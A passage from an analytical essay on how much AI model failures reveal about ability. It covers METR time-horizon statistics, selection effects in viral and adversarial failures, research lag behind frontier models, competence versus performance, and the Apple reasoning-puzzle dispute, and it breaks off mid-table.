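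A sceptic may fairly object that the argument is about how often a model gets everyday questions wrong, not whether its horizon is 160 or 320 minutes. Suppose the error rate is either 1% or 20%. A wrong answer to one randomly chosen question is 20 times as likely at the higher rate, so it is substantial evidence for that rate. The horizon doesn't settle this dispute, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. A single failure can therefore be strong evidence about everyday reasoning but weak evidence about the trend in software ability.

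### Several failures

Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent. Two random failures on different one-minute tasks favour the 160-minute horizon by 3.3 to 1, three by 6 to 1, five by nearly 20 to 1, and ten by about 380 to 1.

These figures leave out the successes. Each pass on a random one-minute task favours the longer horizon, but only by a factor of about 1.0055, so it takes about 108 passes to cancel one failure. Five failures on their own look like 20-to-1 evidence for the shorter horizon, but if they came from about 540 random tasks, they are no evidence either way. Anyone presenting a list of random failures therefore needs to say how many tasks the model attempted. Failures that people searched for need a different calculation.

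One-minute tasks are also an inefficient way to tell strong models apart. A model with a 320-minute horizon passes a 320-minute task half the time, while a model with a 160-minute horizon passes it about 35% of the time. The weaker model is only 1.3 times as likely to fail, a lower ratio than on a one-minute task, but passes and failures are both common on the long task and both are informative. If the sceptic's 160-minute figure is right, one attempt at the long task provides on average as much evidence as about 24 attempts at one-minute tasks.

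Repeating the same task adds much less evidence than trying different ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), an analysis of METR's repeated runs, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets, either every run passed or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have been true of about 60% of the sets. Zhao suggests that runs launched in the same batch may also be correlated because they share infrastructure.

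METR has tried a version of its model that allows for this, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task. With that correlation added to the example, ten straight failures on different one-minute tasks favour the shorter horizon by 380 to 1, but ten straight failures on the same task favour it by only about 2.1 to 1. Nearly all the evidence in the same-task case comes from the first failure, and the other nine mainly show that the model can't do that task. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's ten wrong answers to the car wash question are only slightly stronger evidence about its general ability than one wrong answer would be.

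### One task in an average

METR's current set has 228 tasks, so failing one of them on every attempt lowers a model's simple average score by 0.44 percentage points. If the model makes six attempts at each task, failing a single attempt lowers the average by 0.07 points.

METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. It sorts its tasks into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. In a family of 16 similar tasks, each counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of its own. An unusual weakness on one kind of puzzle therefore lowers a model's estimate less than it would if every task counted equally.

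A small change in a model's average score produces a larger change in its estimated time horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 online essay, pointed out that Opus 4.5 had an overall score of about 75%, compared with 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for OpenAI's o3. At the time, METR estimated their horizons at 289, 138 and 94 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 with a score five points higher. At that rate, one more or one fewer success among the 170 tasks then in use would change a horizon by roughly 9%. That is small compared with METR's error bars, which have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction.

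A few hard tasks can change an estimate much more. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks from its set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. METR traced almost all of the difference to a few long research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

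### How easy failures bend the curve

An easy failure can have an odd effect on METR's fitted curve. METR chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed results as probable as possible, which means maximising

Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

Here *S* is the model's observed success rate on a task, *p* is the curve's predicted success rate and *w* is the task's weight. A failure adds 0.69 (−log 0.5) to the curve's loss if the predicted rate was 50%, and 6.9, ten times as much, if it was 99.9%.

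The fitting procedure can avoid that penalty by making the curve flatter, so that it predicts more failures on easy tasks. For a model with a fixed 50% horizon of 320 minutes, flattening has these effects:

| Slope per doubling | Predicted failures on one-minute tasks | 80% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 96 minutes |
| 0.6 | 0.67% | 65 minutes |
| 0.4 | 3.5% | 29 minutes |

A few unexpected failures on trivial tasks can sharply cut the 80% horizon, even if the model performs no worse on tasks that take half an hour or an hour.

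The 50% horizon can even go up. Suppose the curve has to match a 70% success rate on four-hour tasks. It then falls to 50% at about 10.6 hours with a slope of 0.6, but at about 17.4 hours with a flatter slope of 0.4. METR's set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little data to show that the flatter curve is wrong for very long tasks.

METR tested this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, which means its failures on easy tasks had raised this headline figure. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because the model was closest to the upper limit of the tasks.

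xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a commonly cited earlier case. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 109 minutes, ahead of o3's 94. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes, however, while o3's was about 20. People who looked through METR's charts noticed that Grok 4 had failed some tasks that take a person two to four seconds, some that take two to four minutes, and some that take two to four hours. Some of them argued that these failures had dragged down its 80% horizon and hidden its true ability.

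The published numbers fit that explanation. Grok 4's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.48 per doubling, and o3's imply about 0.62. Grok 4's curve therefore predicts failure on 3.6% of one-minute tasks, about twice o3's rate. But these numbers don't prove the explanation, because the confidence intervals for the models' 50% horizons overlap almost completely (48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3). METR's procedure at the time also contained a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that made every curve slightly too flat. METR didn't re-estimate Grok 4 when it enlarged its task set, so nobody has checked the explanation against the newer tasks.

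METR's January 2026 note on limitations gives the general reason for results like these. The curve's two parameters aren't enough to fit its top and bottom separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. It can fall when a model gets better at long tasks. The note favors a more flexible curve, but says METR has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

A simpler remedy is to give every model the same slope, so that a few silly mistakes by one model can't flatten its curve very much. In METR's March comparison, this version made the best predictions for families of tasks left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian similarly found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared slope, though, the result contains even less information about where the mistakes were.

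### Recovering the horizon from the average score

*How to game the METR plot* makes the broader criticism that the steady upward trend in METR's graph can be recovered without looking at which tasks any model passed. Its author did this using only each model's overall accuracy, the known lengths of the tasks and an assumed constant slope of 0.7. In the essay's words, a model could be wrong on the short tasks and right on the long ones "for all you care".

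The mathematics supports this when the slope is fixed. The most probable value of *h* is then the one that satisfies

Σ w × (S − p) = 0

The horizon is the value that makes the weighted average of the predictions equal the weighted average of the results, and nothing else about the results affects it. If a model starts failing a three-second task and passing an eight-hour task of equal weight, its horizon stays the same.

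METR's standard method lets the slope vary, which adds a second condition:

Σ w × log t × (S − p) = 0

The lengths of the failed tasks now matter too, which is how failures on easy tasks change the shape of the curve. The kind of error still doesn't matter. A baffling error on a one-minute task has the same effect as an understandable error on another one-minute task of equal weight.

The essay then claims that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves produce the same exponential trend, and posted a crude straight-line version as an example. On this account, the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of the time humans take to do them, and models' raw scores on those tasks have risen at a roughly steady rate. Equal gains in score therefore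 multiply the horizon by equal factors.

This reply deals with the charge of tautology. The curve doesn't require scores to rise on a particular schedule, and a year without better scores would leave the line flat. Nguyen and Fithian also note that the models' release dates play no part in the fitting. They treat the exponential growth as an empirical finding and don't dispute it.

The employee also justified summarising a model with one number by saying that models fairly consistently do worse on METR's longer tasks, though how consistently is debatable. Another commenter re-ran the analysis without the shortest tasks, which take a person less than a minute, and found that length accounted for about half of the variation in average success rates, compared with 83% when those tasks were included. A curve that must fall as tasks get longer also cannot reproduce the results in METR's charts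 for Opus 4.5, which passed about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours but about half of those that take four to 16.

The essay's warning about small samples is stronger. METR's original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range of the leading models' horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had been avoiding training in that area for safety reasons, but offers no direct evidence. The task topics were public, so a company could also have trained for them, deliberately or not.

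One of METR's original authors agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the method's main limitations. Another commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other sets of tasks. A few odd results in 2025 could badly distort the estimate for one model but barely change a slope measured across models whose horizons range from seconds to hours.

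The trend is robust to odd failures partly because they count for little or nothing in its calculation. A failure inside the test set changes the model's success rate by a fraction of a percentage point, and the task's length also matters if the fitted slope can vary. A failure outside the set has no effect. The car wash question is not among METR's 228 tasks, so METR's trend line would have been the same whether Opus 4.5 had chosen to walk or to drive. The steadiness of the line is therefore no evidence that the mistake was unimportant.

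## How selection shapes the failures we see

A failure on a one-minute task favours a 160-minute time horizon over a 320-minute one by about 1.8 to 1. This ratio assumes the task was picked at random, but the car wash question became famous because four chatbots got it wrong. Hardly anyone would have heard of it if they had all said "drive". A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the way cases turn out affects which ones we see. Failures that reach the public have usually been selected in several ways. People try many prompts, post the most striking wrong answers, and keep citing them after better models have come out.

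### Searching for failures

Suppose people try a model on 1,000 different one-minute tasks, and one of them then announces that it failed. If *p* is the chance of failure on each task, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the two horizons above, *p* is 0.67% and 1.22%.

| Tries | At least one failure, 320-minute horizon | At least one failure, 160-minute horizon | Likelihood ratio |
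| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67% | 1.22% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 11.6% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 49% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 300 | 87% | 97% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

After 1,000 tries, someone was almost certain to find a failure whichever horizon is right, so the announcement is no evidence for either. Searching can also eliminate a much larger ratio. One wrong answer to a random everyday question favours a 20% error rate over a 1% rate by 20 to 1, but in 1,000 questions at least one error is practically certain at both rates.

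The number of failures would still help distinguish the two horizons. A model with the longer horizon should fail about seven of the 1,000 tasks, and a model with the shorter one about 12. Exactly 12 failures would favour the shorter horizon by about 5 to 1, and seven would favour the longer one by nearly 4 to 1. But a reader who sees a single screenshot doesn't know how many tries there were or how many failed.

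Real searches are also less random than this. People aim at suspected weak spots and try variations on prompts that almost cause a failure, so they find failures sooner than the formula predicts. Those failures are even weaker evidence of how the model usually performs.

Few people who post a failure say how long they looked for it. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) is unusual in giving the results of all 157 of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-3, not only the failures. The tests used about 80 distinct examples, almost all at two different settings. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) gives the totals as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

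But much of the selection had happened before this count began. The two critics had designed the questions to be hard. They had then tested them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown away any that it answered sensibly, without recording how many. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless" for these reasons.

The collection is still evidence about the failure rate, because two people can only try so many questions by hand. If the model behind AI Dungeon had failed only 1% of such questions, they would have needed to try about 8,000 to collect 80 failures. The model probably failed far more than 1% of them.

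Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, describes a later batch as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He left out about ten correct answers to one story, along with some standard puzzles he expected GPT-3 to solve. Readers can use a note like this to roughly correct for the selection.

The same arithmetic applies to predictions about future failures. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failed reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. If they tried 500 prompts that day, a model that was wrong only 1% of the time would give them about five failures. Whether they won would depend heavily on what "lots" meant. Marcus added that they might find fewer howlers per attempt than with GPT-3. That rate is a much better measure of whether the model has improved.

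### Test sets made of failures

Some researchers systematically search for tasks that a particular system fails and collect them into an *adversarial test set*. Usually, people write questions that a model answers in real time, and they earn more for questions it gets wrong. The finished test generally contains only the questions the model got wrong.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why a model's score on a test built from its own errors is uninformative. Someone can build such a test for any model that makes errors, and the model will score 0% on it whether it is usually right 99.9% of the time or half the time.

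The method would work on people too. Many language questions call for judgement, so even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority answer. That person would score 0% on a test made up only of the questions where they disagreed. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

Models that resemble the target will also do badly on a test built from its mistakes. Suppose that models A, B and C each get 90% of ordinary questions right, and that researchers build a test from the questions A got wrong. B, which resembles A, might get only 20% of them right, while C, whose mistakes are unrelated to A's, would get about 90% right. The test would rank C far above B, and B above A, even though all three are equally accurate on ordinary questions.

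In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls these distortions "ranking artifacts". He still sees promise in using adversarial questions to train models, study how they go wrong, and compare the robustness of a known group of models. To measure ability, he recommends paying careful workers to collect a representative sample of the language that matters and check every item. This is slow, but he thinks a small test is enough.

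The car wash question works like an adversarial test with one item. Because it spread after popular chatbots failed it, other models with similar training were likely to fail it too. The many wrong answers in Wunderlich's test therefore don't show how often those models got everyday questions wrong.

Researchers sometimes overlook this difference. Bowman cites a paper that used results from a well-known adversarial test to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The test's writers had kept questions because particular models failed them, so low scores on it could not support such a general claim.

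### Sharing failures

Most people learn of failures from social media, where users are more likely to post a ridiculous answer than a correct one. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong, and users post one in 100 of its wrong answers but only one in 10,000 of its right ones. Out of a million questions, they post about 100 wrong answers and 99 right ones. Someone who saw only the posts would think the model failed about half the time.

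The number of posted failures also depends on how many people use the model. If its error rate halves while its use grows fourfold, it makes twice as many mistakes in total. We should therefore expect a steady supply of viral failures from a popular product, whether it is improving quickly or not at all.

### Citing old failures

People can go on citing a published failure for years. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading-comprehension questions so that many leading systems failed them but people did not. Bowman found that highly cited later papers used this result as evidence about "current" systems. But the experiment predated modern pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text, and newer models had already made far fewer errors on the same questions.

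Even newly published research often tests old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a language-technology conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. In a similar check of another conference later that year, it was two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but even the shorter lag was long enough to change conclusions. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested with much the same code, scored 96%.

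Researchers can have good reasons for the delay. Careful analysis takes time, and they often use an older model to reproduce effects others have already found. A worse reason is that a new method looks more impressive when the old ones are described unflatteringly. Whatever the reason, anyone reading the whole literature ends up comparing the newest models' successes with earlier models' weaknesses.

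Bowman proposes a rule for anyone who describes a model's failure. They should make clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in that area;
- whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He applies the rule only to failures because developers try to fix a model's failures in the next model, but are likely to make sure that it can still do what the last one did. An old success is therefore a better guide to current models than an old failure. There are exceptions, such as the car wash question, on which GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

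### How long the lag is now

Several audits published in 2026 measured the delay again, with much larger samples than Bowman's. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 medical papers on language models. About half named a model in the title or abstract, and for these the researchers calculated the time from the newest named model's release to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

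Some of this increase was bound to happen, since any model that researchers keep using gets older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculate that the average would have reached nearly 33 months if researchers had stuck to the mix of model families they used in 2023. Researchers were moving to newer models, but too slowly to keep the lag constant.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The difference came from the 62% of trials that tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of families still under active development, trials lagged no further behind than other papers, which suggests that slow research methods were not the main cause. However, only 22 trials tested a current family, so a small delay due to slow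 methods could have gone unnoticed.

An 18-month lag matters a lot if models are improving quickly. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the 50% time horizon of the best models grows about sevenfold in 18 months, and at a doubling time of four months it grows more than twentyfold. Those figures are for software tasks, and medical skill may have grown more slowly.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the lag in ability instead of time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested in each of 12,668 papers with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is about nine months of progress at Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap was widening by about four points a year.

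The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The evidence that academic papers lag behind the best models is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

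They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, not the models tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) shows how a change of grammar can turn a result about one model into a general claim. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will still be true in ten years, but if the same result is reported as "Large language models achieve 68%", it may be false by the time it is read.

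Iacono checked 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026 and found that the newest model each one tested was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. He chose the 40 for variety, not at random, so the figures describe only this sample.

Critics of AI don't seem to use older models than its admirers do. Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions lag further behind the best model than papers with positive ones. The negative papers were 0.29 points closer to it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the same delay makes old failures more misleading than old successes. The best current model probably passes a test that a 2023 model passed, but it may well also pass one that the 2023 model failed. Gringras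 and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies on newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would have changed.

### Why users may meet more failures than the average suggests

Users can also get a worse impression of a model than its average score gives, even if they don't look for failures. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why with an imaginary bridge. The river is the range of tasks people might give a model, and the bridge's pylons are the tasks whose answers the model has learned. For a task between pylons, the model estimates the answer from the nearest tasks it has learned, and its estimates are least reliable in the middle of a long span.

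Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A random point on the bridge is more likely to be on a long span because long spans take up more of the bridge. A walker who would accept an average of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the bridge looks safe by the engineer's figure.

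In the full model, Gans scatters the known tasks at random, with an average of *λ* per unit of distance. The average gap between neighbours is then 1/λ, but the average gap around a randomly chosen task is 2/λ. He measures error by the variance of the model's estimate. Averaged across any gap, this variance is one-sixth of the gap's length. A user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap between neighbours.

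Making the AI model bigger adds pylons. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain how benchmark scores can improve while people keep running into surprising failures. But Gans's model is no reason to doubt the trend, because the average span under the walker's feet also halves, from 6.8 metres to 3.4. The user's experience therefore improves at the same rate as the engineer's average.

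Whether real users resemble the walker depends on how the benchmark chose its tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of what users ask, the average already gives long spans their full weight, and users should see failures about as often as the score implies. The average is too high if the benchmark weights every span equally or takes too many tasks from areas that the training covered well. Gans's argument is theoretical and offers no data on actual benchmarks.

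He also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. But AI companies have good reason to train their models most heavily on what customers ask for, which would put more of those tasks on short spans. Users can also learn to avoid the long spans. A programmer who learns which jobs a model does badly will stop giving it those jobs, and may then see fewer failures than you would expect from the average.

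### Choosing the successes

People who want to make a model look good can select its results just as easily. Suppose a system completes some task in one attempt out of 20. If its developer records 100 attempts, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one success to show the public. A system that succeeded half the time would also be practically certain to produce one. A single impressive demonstration is therefore almost no evidence of reliability unless the developer reveals the number of attempts.

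Developers can also control who gets to look for failures. Marcus recounts that OpenAI told him in 2020 that he would get access to GPT-3, then never followed up. OpenAI didn't open the model to the public until November 2021, about 18 months after announcing it. In the meantime, he and Davis relied on a volunteer to run their prompts. They also borrowed access to OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, but tried only 14 prompts because they didn't want to impose. When so few outsiders can test a system, a lack of published failures is weak evidence that it works well.

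Academic papers have overstated successes too. Bowman, whose main complaint is about exaggerated failures, cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. Several later studies found the claim badly overstated. He also describes repeated discoveries that models with high benchmark scores were surprisingly brittle, and thinks these disappointments made researchers too pessimistic about later results.

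A company can also choose which benchmark results to announce. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, and its scores on 20 benchmarks move up or down by chance. About ten will rise, and a table of just those ten would look like broad progress. Iacono lists gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points that OpenAI reported on four benchmarks for GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5. He warns that comparisons like these can reflect changes to the prompts, tools and testing software as well as improvements in the model. Readers also can't tell from a list of gains whether other scores fell.

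METR's trend line is less vulnerable to this kind of selection because METR runs its own tests and counts failures as well as successes. Its choice of tasks, mostly from software, can still favour some abilities over others.

### Retesting old failures

One way to check for progress is to give a new model the questions that an old one got wrong. Scott Alexander did this in 2022 with six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four of them clearly right. Marcus quotes Davis's objection that Alexander "only tested examples that the old version got wrong, so he couldn't detect backsliding".

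The bias can be large. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 questions, independently on each run. On the first run, it fails about 30. If someone reruns those 30 on the same model, it will pass about 21, so it will seem to have fixed 70% of its mistakes without having improved. Rerunning the other 70 questions would reveal the error, because the model would fail about 21 of them, leaving its total score at about 70.

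The size of the bias depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose instead that it always passes 60 of the questions, always fails 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. It still passes 70 on average and fails 30, but rerunning the failures appears to fix only about five. If it gave the same answer to each question every time, a rerun would fix none. METR's agents were somewhere in between, since their repeated runs at a task usually all passed or all failed.

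The GPT-3 tests of 2020 suggest the effect was substantial for models of that period. Marcus and Davis kept only questions that AI Dungeon failed to answer sensibly, yet GPT-3, a version of the same model, passed 71 of the 157 tests, or 45%. The comparison is rough because the game may have used different settings and instructions, but many of those failures evidently didn't repeat.

This makes Alexander's result hard to interpret. If an unimproved model would have passed 45% of the old failures on a second try, it would get at least four out of six right about a quarter of the time. If it would have passed only one in six, as in the more consistent example above, its chance of getting at least four right would be about 1%. With six questions and one answer to each, we can't tell progress from luck unless we know how much the old model's answers varied.

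Davis then compared the two versions on the full set of questions. By Marcus's summary, the newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old mistakes, but got worse on other questions. The difference was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts had suggested. Marcus still agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. He objected that the models still had no real understanding of the world, and a higher pass rate alone could not settle whether they did.

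Famous failures are also less reliable as test questions because developers can read them too. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a retest of known failures. GPT-3 had previously invented reasons for an odd correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but in the retest it replied every time that there was no known reason. A developer might have corrected that particular answer, or the newer model might have been better at such questions, and the repeated answer fits both explanations.

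New questions of the same kind can help distinguish a fixed failure instance from a fixed failure class. If a model now handles the famous prompt but fails unfamiliar versions as often as before, its developer has fixed only the instance. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same unfamiliar questions, ask each question several times, and count the answers that got worse as well as those that got better.

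## When the failure belongs to the test

Even when a current model fails a randomly chosen question, the question may be at fault. A wrong answer is evidence about the model and the test together. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that, in general, a hypothesis predicts the result of an experiment only in combination with other assumptions, such as that the instruments are working. If the predicted result doesn't appear, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result alone doesn't show which.

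Tests of AI models rest on the assumptions that the wording is clear, the input reaches the model in a usable form, the model has enough room to work out and write its answer, and the answer key is correct. If any of these is false, a model that can do the task can still fail the test.

Faulty questions weaken the evidence from every failure. Suppose 5% of everyday questions are so flawed that the marker rejects any answer. Models that fail 20% and 1% of the sound questions will then fail 24% and about 6% of the whole set, so the likelihood ratio for one random failure drops from 20 to about 4.

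### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists deal with this problem by separating competence from performance, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim".

Babies who drop their favourite toys may have poor control of their hands rather than no understanding of gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees' failure to speak English might likewise be due to their vocal tract, so researchers had human parents raise one, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn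 human language.

Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be equally careful, and takes three methods from research on image recognition:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Tiny changes to a photograph can fool an image classifier without people noticing them. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to turn a cat into a "dog" also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
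- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** One classifier labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to choose from a list agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each of them.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, then fail abruptly when the patch shrinks a little further. Machines seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had picked the patches using human tests. With patches picked for machines, the machines also failed abruptly.

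In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that failure on a test always means the ability is missing. In their view, AI researchers often ask whether a success shows real competence but almost never whether a failure shows its absence.

In one study, people beat language models at grammar in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

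A model can also fail a test because of the required answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may be unable to answer in that format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Critics often judge people's mistakes more generously than models' mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. A critic with this habit blames a person's grammatical slip on tiredness but treats the same slip by a model as proof that the model doesn't know the grammar.

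### Ambiguous wording

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had completed badly. One was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which GPT-2 continued with "Spanish". In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander reports that a later version of GPT-3 gave the same answer. He defends it on the grounds that GPT-3 had learned to continue text as a person might have written it, and Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model answered "English".

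Another prompt, about someone who left their keys in a pub and went home, ended with "My keys are now". GPT-3's completion put them in the narrator's purse. Alexander thought the word "now" suggested that the keys had moved. He first reworded the prompt to ask where they would be the next morning, and GPT-3's answer was "gone". He then wrote the problem as a plain question, and the answer was that they were on the table in the bar.

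The Trenton rewording is persuasive because the complaint about the original prompt makes sense no matter what the model answers. The keys example is weaker because Alexander kept changing the prompt until he got the expected answer, so he was selecting for success much as critics select for failure. He also tried a similar example for each of Marcus's prompts, to check that OpenAI hadn't patched the originals, but he doesn't list those answers, so we can't tell how many of the model's correct answers would also have changed with the wording.

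### Letters and tokens

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Before a language model receives text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are common chunks such as short words and parts of longer ones, and replaces each with a number. If "strawberry" arrives as one number for "straw" and another for "berry", the model doesn't receive the individual letters, so it must have learned how those chunks are spelled to count the r's.

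A person doing the same task can see the letters. A fairer comparison would put spaces between them, so that each letter usually becomes its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the tokens were probably the obstacle, but if it still miscounts, it has trouble with the counting itself.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.) Lewis and Mitchell then tried puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. When the models' scores fell, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly unless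 they could run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the list.

Whether such a failure matters depends on the claim being tested. A model that fails an analogy problem because it miscounts may still be able to reason by analogy, but a question about the letters in "strawberry" is a test of counting. Even though a model gets that question wrong because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, it still can't do what the user asked.

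### Apple's puzzles and the limits on output

In June 2025 a team at Apple set off the biggest recent argument about faulty tests. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger in steps:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
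- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that don't write out their reasoning. It took 25 samples at each puzzle size, with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped with medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero, and in Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started writing out less reasoning, although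 they had most of their budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The team concluded that the models' reasoning might face fundamental barriers.

Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors and was alarmed by how far it had spread. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it "pathetic" that people were still circulating it as a real rebuttal. But Lawsen's reply raised two serious objections, and the Apple team changed the experiments in its revised paper in response to both.

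One objection was that the answers were too long. The models had to list every move, and Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
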